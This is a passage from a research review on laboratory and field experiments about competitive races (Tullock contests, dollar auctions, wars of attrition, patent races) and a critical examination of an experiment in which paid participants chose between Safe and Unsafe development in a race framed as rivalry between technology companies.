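Most contest experiments also assume that losers don't care who beats them. In AI, a developer may believe that one rival would use the technology responsibly and another would not. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, compared three-player contests with and without such preferences, designing both to have the same equilibrium. Participants overbid as usual when losers were indifferent to the winner's identity. When it affected their earnings, total spending did not differ significantly from the equilibrium.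 Spending in a race could still be high when players care who wins, because a player who fears a particular rival has more at stake, and the equilibrium takes this into account.

People usually overbid less as they repeat a contest, although their bids rarely fall to the equilibrium level. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton found that information about rivals' choices reduced overbidding over 60 rounds. Companies that release one model after another may also learn this way, but only if later rounds resemble earlier ones.

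Letting contestants talk reduces overbidding much more. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang found that when two contestants could communicate, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that one player often paid the other to avoid a contest, even when neither could enforce the deal. In related experiments, pairs often settled the contest by tossing a coin, even when the result was not binding.

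These results count against the prediction that competitors cannot keep agreements. But agreement is unusually easy in the laboratory, because both sides know what the prize is worth and can quickly see whether the other has cheated. Two AI companies that made a similar deal to spend less might also break competition law.

Theory predicts the direction of people's responses better than it predicts the amount they spend. Sheremeta's 2018 review concludes that total spending rises with the value of the prize and the number of players, as the equilibrium predicts. These findings are more likely to apply outside the laboratory than the 72 percent figure.

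### Overbidding and dangerous racing

In a standard contest the prize is fixed, so any spending leaves the players worse off as a group. But research can also benefit people outside the race, and Sheremeta notes that a government might therefore welcome extra spending in a patent race. Suppose four companies spend a total of 155 points on a prize worth 120, losing 35 between them. Society still gains 15 if their discoveries are worth 50 to everyone else, but it loses 85 if the research instead causes accidents that do 50 points of harm to other people.

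We can't tell from the contest model which of these will happen, because its players choose only how much to spend. They have no safety work to skip and can't cause an accident.

Overbidding by a real company might improve or harm safety. A company that has spent too much on chips may cut its testing budget, while one that has raised more money than it needs can afford both chips and testing. The race game by Fernández Domingos and Han doesn't test this connection either, because its players cannot choose how much to spend. An experiment could test it by letting players divide a budget between raffle tickets and insurance against an accident that destroys the prize. If larger groups bought more tickets and less insurance, overbidding would look like a safety problem as well as a waste of money.

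## Escalation, giving up and risk-taking in multi-round laboratory races

In a Tullock contest, everyone decides how much to spend before anyone knows who is ahead, but AI developers spend over many years and can see roughly how far their rivals have got. A company that falls behind can spend more to catch up, take bigger risks or drop out. Researchers study these choices with games that last several rounds.

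### The dollar auction

One of the simplest of these games is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing. According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), Shubik and his colleagues played it at parties, and he recommended a large crowd that had not yet started to calculate.

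Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, works through an example in which bids rise by 5 cents at a time. A has just bid 50 cents against B's 45. If B stops, B loses 45 cents. If B bids 55 cents and wins, B gains 45 cents, so B raises, and the auctioneer is now sure of a profit. Later A bids $1 against B's 95 cents. Stopping would cost B 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 would cost only 5 cents, so B raises again. Neither bidder can now make money, but whoever is behind would still lose less by winning than by stopping.

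The reason never goes away. Let V be the prize, B₀ the player's current bid, B₁ the next one and p the chance that the rival will then stop. Raising is worthwhile if pV − B₁ is greater than −B₀, which means

p > (B₁ − B₀)/V

Raising a bid from 95 cents to $1.05 for a $1 prize is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the other player then stops is more than 10 percent. Only the extra 10 cents counts, because the player has to pay the first 95 cents either way. The threshold for a 10-cent raise is the same when the bids reach $5 or $50. If both players always think the other's chance of stopping is slightly above 10 percent, neither will stop.

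Bidding more than a dollar isn't always a mistake, though. If two players each stop with a probability of exactly 10 percent at every turn, neither can do better by changing strategy, and they don't lose money on average. About 12 percent of their auctions would still go past a dollar. Once A had bid $1, the final bids would average $1.45 and $1.40, a total of $2.85 for a dollar. To show that people escalate irrationally, an experiment has to find that auctions go past a dollar much more often than 12 percent of the time.

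The psychologist Allan Teger ran many dollar auctions in laboratories and classrooms and reported them in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980), which Costanza reviews. People started bidding for various reasons, but their motives became more alike as the price approached a dollar. They wanted to recover their money, avoid the embarrassment of quitting, prove that they were the best or punish the other bidder. Each felt that the other was forcing them to continue and must be crazy, without realising that the other was in the same position.

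Undergraduates, graduate students and professors bid in much the same way, and some game theory experts bid more than a dollar. Classes of trainee military officers also bid similarly, but their audiences cheered the bidders on and asked for more auctions. Costanza's review doesn't report how many auctions went past a dollar, and an audience may itself encourage people to keep bidding.

### Dollar auctions without an audience

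In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike removed the audience by having participants in Switzerland bid anonymously by computer, in groups of four, for 10 Swiss francs. Participants first had to pass a test on the rules. Some groups then tried measures that might prevent escalation, such as writing down the most they were willing to bid.

| Participants | Groups that bid more than 10 francs |
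|---|---|
| Students, first auction | 6 of 7 |
| The same students, second auction | 1 of 7 |
| Students who had first played an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 |
| Students who had set themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
| Students who had seen the losses of earlier groups | 1 of 7 |
| Executives, first auction | 4 of 7 |
| The same executives, second auction | 3 of 7 |

Seven groups are too few to tell whether students and executives differ. But the fall from six groups to one is large, and both students and executives bid significantly less the second time. The executives' average loss fell from 5.07 francs to 1.18. Seeing other people's losses also helped, which gives reason to hope that AI developers can learn from the losses in someone else's race.

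Setting a limit didn't help. Of the 28 students who set one, 24 chose 10 francs or less, but 11 bid more than their own limit despite an on-screen warning. One of their auctions reached 111 francs. Because the limits were not binding, this is a reason to doubt a company's private resolution to stop at a certain point, but not to doubt a rule that somebody else enforces.

Hafenbrädl and Woike then ran larger experiments online, in which people bid for 50 cents against a computer. In the first, 50 people who received no help bid an average of 64.6 cents. In the second, which had 1,001 participants across all conditions, those who received no help bid an average of 42.2 cents, less than the prize. Most of these people still lost money, because the computer kept bidding up to 110 cents and anyone who stopped earlier had to pay without winning the prize. The researchers suggest that the money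 at stake mattered more to participants in the second experiment because it was a larger share of their total earnings. If so, escalation may be weaker when people take the losses seriously.

Penny auctions also provide evidence from real markets. In these auctions, a website charges a fee for every bid, and the last person to bid wins. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2015) shows that in equilibrium the average profit from each bid is zero, unless the auction ends immediately. But in data on 166,000 real auctions, the average profit margin was more than 50 percent, so the bidders as a group lost heavily. Individuals may learn to stay away, but a website can keep making money from new bidders who haven't learned yet.

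### Wars of attrition

In a war of attrition, two players pay for every second they stay in, and whoever stays longer wins the prize. It resembles a dollar auction, except that if both players have the same costs, the winner pays no more than the loser's final bid. People nevertheless tend to stop too early.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had pairs of participants compete for 100 points over 24 rounds. In the main version, each player's cost was between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second, and neither knew the other's cost. In equilibrium, the average fight would last about 14 seconds. When players watched the clock and decided when to quit, fights lasted roughly 11 seconds, about 21 percent less than in equilibrium. When they chose a stopping time in advance, fights were about 11 percent shorter than in equilibrium. Players didn't move closer to the equilibrium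 with practice.

A tacit truce probably doesn't explain this, since people who met the same opponent six times in a row fought about as long as people who changed opponents every round. Risk aversion could explain some of it, because cautious players should quit sooner. But risk aversion by itself would not make people quit sooner when they watch a clock than when they choose a time in advance.

These results seem to contradict the dollar auction because the researchers judged bids by different standards. Hafenbrädl and Woike compared bids with the value of the prize, while Hörisch and Kirchkamp compared them with the equilibrium. In equilibrium, a player whose cost is 2.42 points per second should be prepared to spend up to 188 points on a prize worth 100. If that player quit after spending 130 points, they would have escalated by the first standard and given up too soon by the second.

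Hafenbrädl and Woike's online participants also played a version in which the cost of staying in rose by 5 cents every five seconds, for a prize of 50 cents. People who played only this game stayed until it had cost them 60.7 cents on average. Those who had just played a dollar auction left at 43.5 cents, so experience of one costly contest made them more cautious in another.

Facing the same opponent repeatedly can have a similar effect. In *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict* (2013), players divided their effort between producing something and fighting over it. They fought considerably less when they met repeatedly, because some groups avoided fighting altogether. AI developers also compete with each other repeatedly, but a company that expects one winner to take everything may not care about later rounds.

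### Why the side behind might give up

In a patent race, companies invest over several rounds, and the first to reach a certain level of knowledge gets the prize. Economic theory often predicts that a company that falls behind will give up. The leader can match any extra effort the follower makes, so the follower would spend more and still lose. Once the follower has given up, the leader can slow down and save money.

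Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it also appears in contests between players of unequal ability. Suppose players A and B compete in a Tullock contest for 120 points, and each ticket costs A 1 point and B 2 points. In equilibrium A buys about 27 tickets and B about 13, whereas each would buy 30 if both paid 1 point per ticket. The weaker player tries less hard, so the stronger player can ease off slightly. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that experiments with Tullock contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments support the effect.

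Races are a harder test because a player who has fallen behind may be as able as the leader. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which companies invest in several stages and luck affects how quickly they advance. In the model, leaders invest more than followers, and one company comes to dominate as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not lead to a near-monopoly. Tied players did invest more near the end of the race, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as a race progresses.

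Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end, which are closer to a market where companies keep releasing new models. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether competition continues or one company establishes a lasting lead. The players responded to these changes much less than the theory predicts. In most versions of the game, one player established a lasting lead, and investment was highest when the rivals were close. They found that a desire to beat the rival explained little of this behaviour. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, fitted better.

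### When followers give up

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, show in more detail how the size of the gap matters. They paid 94 people in Montreal to compete in pairs in ten races. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of money, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each also received a free point, to represent what companies learn from each other.

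In equilibrium, tied players both buy two points every round. If they start from zero, each spends 4.8 units over six rounds and they share the prize, so together they earn 10.4. If one player starts two points ahead, the follower should give up at once. The leader can then buy one point a round for 14 rounds and keep 17.2 units, and the players' total spending falls from 9.6 units to 2.8.

The players followed this prediction only when the gap was large. The table shows how often they bought each number of points.

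| Position at the start of the round | No points | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

Followers who were two points behind usually competed as hard as they could, although the equilibrium strategy was to quit. At gaps of five or more points, followers bought nothing about 94 percent of the time. That figure overstates the effect of distance, because a player who gives up at a gap of three soon falls much further behind and is counted again at the larger gaps. But this alone does not easily explain why far fewer followers tried their hardest at four points behind than at two.

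Trying to catch up rarely worked, as players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Choices moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, so some followers probably learned not to try.

Unlike in Zizzo's races, leaders in Kassab and Xie's races invested more than followers on average. This difference may be because luck played a part in Zizzo's races, so a follower could hope for a breakthrough. In Kassab and Xie's races each investment bought a known number of points, and a leader who bought two points every round could not lose. In both experiments, though, followers who were close behind kept competing. AI research is uncertain enough that a company may see itself as close behind even when its rival has a substantial lead.

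Kassab and Xie also summarise an experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition in the product market increased research spending by companies that were level with their rivals and reduced it by companies that were behind. In another experiment, Silipo let players cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to agree to cooperate, but they tended to stop as they neared the finish. This gives some support to the prediction that agreements between AI developers will fail, and suggests that failure becomes more likely as developers get closer to the prize.

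### Taking risks to catch up

A player who is behind can sensibly give up, but can also sensibly take a bigger risk. In a winner-take-all race, losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

Suppose a follower is 10 points behind with one round left. A safe project and a risky one would yield the same progress on average, but with a standard deviation of 5 points for the safe project and 20 for the risky one. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the follower has about an 8 percent chance of winning when both players choose the safe project. If only the follower switches to the risky project, the chance rises to about 31 percent. Switching would improve the follower's chance of winning even if it reduced their average progress by up to 19 points.

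The leader has the opposite interest and would normally play safe. But if both players would be making the same bet, for example on a new training method that will work for everyone or for no one, the leader can protect the lead by copying the follower, since both will advance or fail together.

Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka tested this reasoning in a two-player tournament published in 2010. Players chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and their choices mostly followed the theory. In that theory, who should gamble depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the two players' luck is correlated. In a separate experiment, Nieken let players choose how much luck would affect their results, and players were reluctant to choose more luck even when it would have raised their average earnings. So competing doesn't by itself make people seek risk, and their position in the tournament probably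 matters.

A competitor that is behind is more likely to reduce its effort when catching up is expensive, progress is predictable and the leader has time to react. It is more likely to take greater risks when a gamble costs little, one success could close the gap and few chances remain. A company could also do both, by cutting its research budget and spending what remains on an idea that is unlikely to work.

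### Spending and safety in a close race

Whether rivals in an AI race will overspend seems to depend as much on the size of the gap between them as on the number of competitors. In Kassab and Xie's races, players wasted more when the race was closer, as theory predicts. In the longer races, those who started level wasted 27 percent of the money they could have earned together, compared with 14 percent for those who started four points apart. In the shorter races, the figures were 14 and 6 percent.

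The pattern reverses when waste is compared with the equilibrium prediction. In equilibrium, players who started level would have wasted 38 percent in the long races and 17 percent in the short ones, and they actually wasted less than that. Players who started unequal would have wasted nothing, so the overspending that incentives cannot explain came from pairs in which one player was behind and did not give up.

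This also bears on the hope that a leading AI developer will use its lead to slow down and do more safety work. Leaders who were two points ahead had little need to hurry if the follower behaved as theory predicts, but they invested the maximum 73 percent of the time. This may have been reasonable, because most followers at that distance were still trying to catch up. A lead may provide time for safety work only if it is large enough that the follower stops trying to catch up.

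The evidence is weaker for the claim that companies cut safety work when they fall behind. The discouragement effect suggests that the pressure to do so may be greatest for a company just behind the leader and weaker for one far behind, because a company that gives up no longer needs to take shortcuts. But a company far behind may also have the most to gain from a gamble, which could make it more willing to cut safety work. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger, because Kassab and Xie's players could reduce their effort but had no risky option, while Nieken and Sliwka's could take risks but couldn't save money by trying less.

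Skipping safety tests also differs from both choices. It can save money and time, so it may appeal even to a company that is too discouraged to spend more. In these tournaments, a failed gamble hurts only the person who took it, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm people who have no stake in the race. To test the claim about safety, an experiment has to offer such a shortcut to players who fall behind and see whether they use it.

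## A laboratory experiment framed as a race between AI companies

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players choose each round between Safe development, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Whoever has gone further at the end wins a prize, but a winner who has made Unsafe choices may lose everything.

### What the players knew

The participants may not have realised that the paper was about AI. They read instructions to represent rival companies in a "technological race" for "technological supremacy", with no mention of AI. Their opinions about AI therefore probably had little influence on their choices. But the experiment can't show whether people take more care when they believe the technology is AI, so its relevance depends on how closely its rules resemble a real AI race.

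The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and each pair played one race.

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and every later round. The expected length was nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten. Players didn't know which round would be the last, so the experiment avoided the final-turn problem in Intelligence Rising and SIGNAL. After each round, players could see both sides' choices, earnings, progress and setback risk, whereas real companies rarely know this much about a rival's safety work.

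The winner's prize was 100 points, worth £2, the same as the fixed payment for taking part. Players earned only 0.6 to 2.4 points per round, so the prize was worth far more than their earnings from the rounds.

A player's setback risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Someone who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60 percent, had a 20 percent risk. A winner who had a setback lost the prize and all their earnings from the race. If the players tied, each received 50 points and faced their own risk. The loser faced no risk, however many Unsafe choices they had made.

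### What each choice was worth

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 1 point per round plus half the prize, for a total of 59 points each. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn 2 points per round plus half the prize, for a total of 68 each, but each may lose it all. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, each has a 90 percent chance of keeping the 68 points, an average of 61.2.

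The table shows expected earnings for these and other combinations. Where the players earn different amounts, the winner's earnings come first.

| Choices over nine rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 and 5.4 | 48.6 and 5.4 | 12.2 and 5.4 |
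| Unsafe once, then Safe, against always Safe | 109.2 and 8.6 | 103.0 and 8.6 | 99.4 and 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe against Safe once, then Unsafe | 106.6 and 16.6 | 47.4 and 16.6 | 11.8 and 16.6 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. Their setbacks can't hurt anyone else, so Unsafe play does no harm on average at this level of risk. Two Safe players do better only when the maximum risk is above about 13 percent. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier theoretical paper that Han worked on, similarly concludes that fast, unsafe development can benefit everyone when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained.

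A player needs to make only one more Unsafe choice than the rival to win. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99.4, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. A rival can therefore easily exploit a promise to play Safe no matter what.

In the last row of the table, a player does better by losing on purpose. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the player expects the rival to choose Unsafe in every round, matching the rival leads to a tie worth 6.8 points on average. A player who instead chooses Safe once and then Unsafe eight times finishes half a step behind, loses the race and keeps 16.6 points for certain. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90 percent chance of losing them, so winning is worth only 11.8 points on average.

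A real AI company might also let a rival go first and let that rival suffer the consequences of a bad product, but coming second would not protect anyone if the rival's AI caused a catastrophe.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for Nash equilibria among four simple strategies. One always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous choice, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, each player in every equilibrium either always chooses Unsafe or starts with Unsafe and then copies, so both choose Unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. If people played these equilibria, the share of Unsafe choices would fall from 100 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent to zero at 90 percent.

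### The two planned tests

A higher maximum risk did not make participants safer, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent.

The experiment was large enough to suggest that a big effect is unlikely. Based on the spread of the data, the true difference is probably no more than about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more after accounting for how players in a pair influence each other. But both risks were high, so the result is weak evidence about whether a company that currently faces almost no penalty for an accident would respond to a serious one.

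The other preregistered prediction was that people who like risk would choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, participants had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70. Their choice did not significantly predict how they played. One possible reason is that Safe play is risky too, so someone who hates uncertainty may choose Unsafe to avoid losing the prize to a faster rival. A single choice between gambles is also a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk.

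After seeing the first results, the researchers revised their model. The new model predicted clearer differences at lower risks, so they added the 10 percent version to test this. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in this version, more often than in any other, and the difference from each of the other versions was just significant (p = 0.049) after correction for multiple comparisons. One figure's caption reverses this result.

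This successful prediction deserves some credit, but the evidence for it is fragile. The researchers ran the three versions at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. The tests also treated the two players in a pair as independent. There was no significant difference between the versions in regressions that allowed for the pairing and controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

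Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the course of each race explains Unsafe play better than the maximum risk does. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the difference disappeared, because the difference was already insignificant in the regression that didn't include the course of the race. Running all three versions again at the same time, with random assignment, would settle whether the difference is real.

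### Copying the rival

The best-supported exploratory finding is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the main regressions, for a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe choice by the rival is associated with a chance of about 65 percent.

The regression that the researchers preregistered to test risk attitudes gives a weaker result for the same comparison, an increase from 50 to 57 percent that narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). This regression gives each pair its own baseline because some pairs were much more Unsafe than others. But a pair may have become Unsafe because its members copied each other, in which case the baseline hides part of the effect. The true association could lie between the two estimates.

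Even a strong association wouldn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. Suppose Ann chooses Unsafe most of the time whatever happens, and Ben copies her. Ben's Unsafe choices will then predict Ann's next choice, even though she ignores him. The researchers acknowledge that, for this kind of reason, their estimates are not causal.

An experiment could solve the problem by replacing the rival with a recorded sequence of choices. The instructions would tell players this, and a computer would decide at random whether the recording showed Safe or Unsafe in, say, the third round. If players who saw Unsafe then chose it more often than those who saw Safe, the rival's choice must have been the cause. People might respond less strongly to a recording than to a live opponent, so some groups should also play against a person, with the computer picking that person's choice at random in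 that one round.

### Falling behind

The paper's title attributes unsafe development to falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly. When the regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but that estimate applies only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. It is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

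The table shows the estimated chance that a player who is one step ahead chooses Unsafe, assuming the same player would have a 50 percent chance of doing so when level. A figure below 50 percent means that leaders are safer and followers less safe, as the paper's title suggests.

| Choices in the previous round | Main regression with first-round choice | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 43% | 43% |
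| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% | 53% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% | 52% |
| Both Unsafe | 55% | 57% |

After both players had chosen Unsafe, the leader was if anything more likely to choose it again. Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers do not report whether each one is significant. But the table does not support a general rule that people who fall behind become less safe.

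The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to study in this experiment because players' own choices determine their position. A player is ahead only if they have chosen Unsafe more often than their rival, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to be ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to make more Unsafe choices than losers, but the rules guarantee this in every race without a tie.

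Apart from fear or a wish to catch up, followers also have a reason to choose Unsafe because it always earns 1.4 points more in the current round, whatever the rival does, and losers never suffer a setback. A player who is sure to lose should therefore choose Unsafe in every remaining round. In reality, a company that trails in an AI race can still cause an accident, and courts and customers can punish it.

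Kassab and Xie used a better method in their patent races, where they decided who started ahead. Here, the computer could give a randomly chosen player a lead of half a step, one step or two. In half the races, losers should face the same setback risk as winners. If followers chose Unsafe more often only when losing protected them from a setback, the explanation would be that they had nothing to lose. If they did so in both kinds of race, a desire to catch up would be the more likely explanation.

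The paper also attributes Unsafe play to "fear of falling behind", but the experiment did not measure fear. A survey afterwards asked participants why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe and whether their opponent had influenced them. The researchers plan to leave the written answers out of their public dataset. An easy first check of the paper's explanation would be to have people analyse those answers without knowing how each participant had played.

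People who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, but the association was no longer significant at the 5 percent level after the researchers accounted for the previous round and race position. They call the pattern "early behavioural momentum", though it could equally mean that some people prefer Unsafe throughout. Researchers could test whether an early choice has a lasting effect by making randomly chosen players begin with Unsafe and then letting them choose freely.

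### What the evolutionary model adds

To explain these patterns, the researchers modeled a large population in which each simulated player follows one of the four strategies. Players race against each other and sometimes compare their earnings with another player's. The more the other player earns, the more likely the first is to copy that player's strategy. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy. Over time, strategies that earn more become more common, and the model predicts how often the population chooses Unsafe.

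How strongly players respond to earnings depends on a parameter called the intensity of selection, β. If another strategy earns D points more, a player who compares the two adopts it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD))

When β is 2, the value in the researchers' reference case, a strategy that earns one point more wins the comparison 88 percent of the time. The model then behaves much like the equilibrium analysis and predicts almost no Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That prediction is far too low, since participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

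The best-fitting version of the model has a β of 0.01 and more random switching. In this version, a strategy that earns 50 points more than another wins a comparison only 62 percent of the time. The model reproduces the general pattern in the data, including the small difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions of the experiment.

This close match is less impressive than it sounds. If the population chose among the four strategies at random, half of all choices would be Unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. The real averages were between 56 and 64 percent, so a model that is mostly noise, with a slight pull towards Unsafe at low risk, would come close.

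The researchers also fitted the model to only three results, one for each level of risk. They chose its strategies after seeing that participants seemed to copy each other, then looked for the best-fitting parameters. Many other models could probably fit these results equally well, including one in which people copy their rivals out of habit and ignore the money.

Another difficulty is that the model describes learning over many races, while each participant played only one, so they had no chance to see which strategies did well and switch to them. People may bring habits to the laboratory from similar situations elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't test this.

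The model is still useful for working out what the rules reward. In the model, for example, unconditional safety does badly when rivals can exploit it, while being willing to match the rival can keep both sides safe if the risk is high. To test the model as a theory of behaviour, researchers could fix its parameters, predict how often people will choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 30 percent, and then run that version of the experiment. They could also let people play 20 races against changing opponents. If the theory is right, Unsafe play should fall over time when the maximum risk is 90 percent and rise when it is 10 percent.

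### Whether competition was the cause

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, not only on the risk that each developer faces. The experiment varied the risk and found little effect, but it didn't vary the competition, since every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. It therefore can't show whether risk or competition matters more. The researchers list this among the study's limitations.

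The experiment lacks a comparison with people who develop the technology alone. Suppose a lone player is certain to receive the prize after the last round, and earns 1 point for each Safe choice and 2.4 for each Unsafe one. Over nine rounds, always choosing Safe yields 109 points. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, even one Unsafe choice reduces the expected total to 99.4. A lone player who understood the rules and cared about money would never choose Unsafe.

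If lone players chose Safe almost every time, competition would explain most of the Unsafe play in the original experiment. But if they chose Unsafe in 40 percent of rounds, perhaps from confusion or boredom, competition would explain only about 16 of the original 56 percentage points. Judging from how much participants varied, about 100 lone players and 100 pairs should be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

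Another group could work alone but win the prize only by beating a target, such as the number of steps an earlier participant took. These players would have a reason to hurry but no human opponent. Comparing all three groups would separate the effect of the incentive to be fast from the effect of any desire to beat another person.

Varying the number of competitors would also help, because theoretical models differ on its effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which everyone dies if unsafe activity exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, dividing the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Races with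 two, three and four players could test which prediction is closer to how people behave, if the rules matched each model's assumptions.

**Harm to other people.** Both of those models are about dangers to everyone, but in the experiment, as in the earlier tournaments, a failed gamble hurts only the player who took it. The choices are therefore evidence about how people gamble with their own money.

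Researchers could change this by making the winner's setback wipe out both players' earnings. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, deliberately losing to an Unsafe rival would then be worth about 1.7 points instead of 16.6. In another version, a setback could cancel a donation to charity instead of the players' earnings. It isn't obvious which way behaviour would change, since some people would be more careful with a charity's money than their own, and others would be less careful because their own money was no longer at risk.

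### Rules, agreements and companies' AI plans

The experiment is part of a larger project. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes plans to test penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements, all with paid participants. The 2026 experiment includes none of these measures. Testing them would be more useful to policymakers than measuring again how often people choose Unsafe. Testing an agreement that players could break would also provide direct evidence on the claim that AI developers will not keep their promises.

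Tests of regulation should measure earnings as well as Unsafe choices, because a rule can make people safer and still leave them worse off. If players would otherwise always choose Unsafe, a perfectly enforced ban on it would raise each player's expected earnings from 27.2 to 59 when the maximum risk is 60 percent. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the ban would lower them from 61.2 to 59.

Some experiments about AI races ask people for their opinions instead of having them compete, so they don't show what people do when a rival can overtake them. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey in which Americans considered randomly assigned arguments about an arms race with China. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a similar exercise with only 42 people.

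Two large field experiments studied real companies, though these were businesses that use AI, not developers of advanced AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries. The researchers told a randomly chosen half what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most firms had underestimated both figures. Firms given this information planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.3 percent for the others.

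Firms were randomly chosen to receive the information, so this is causal evidence that news about other firms changes a company's plans. The race experiment cannot provide such evidence. Firms responded mainly to their beliefs about domestic competitors. When a firm expected the share of domestic competitors investing in AI to be one percentage point higher, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. This difference may not hold for leading AI developers, which compete for customers worldwide.

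A company may also follow its competitors without feeling pressure from them, because their investment suggests that AI is profitable. Baumann and colleagues found stronger effects in less concentrated markets, which fits a fear of falling behind. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. Information about competitors made those firms 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots, but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. The researchers could not rule out a modest effect on AI, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

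Neither study asked about safety, and both measured plans instead of actual spending. A similar study of safety could tell a random half of the companies that build products on AI models how much testing their competitors do before release, and later check how much testing each company did. If companies that learned their competitors tested very little then cut their own testing, that would be much better evidence for the copying that seems to occur between pairs of online participants.

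## Whether laboratory results hold for experts, companies and governments

A volunteer in a laboratory race decides alone, within minutes, with a few pounds at stake. The chief executive of an AI company has years of experience, a board, a large staff and billions of dollars to spend. Researchers have tested the effects of several of these differences separately, though mostly in games that are not about AI.

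### Experienced professionals

*Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) reviews 13 studies that compared professionals with students. In nine of them, professionals responded to the game's incentives much as students did. In the other four, professionals were more often further from the theoretical prediction than students were, rather than closer to it.

Some of these differences come from habits that people learned at work. In a 1985 study by Burns, nine wool buyers and nine students bid in auctions for identical goods. Prices fell sharply during each auction, but seven of the buyers said they hadn't noticed. In their trade a lower price can mean poorer wool, so they had learned to ignore such changes. The students earned much more. However, they had to write an assessed essay about the exercise, while the buyers competed to be named best trader, so the groups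 may also have had different goals.

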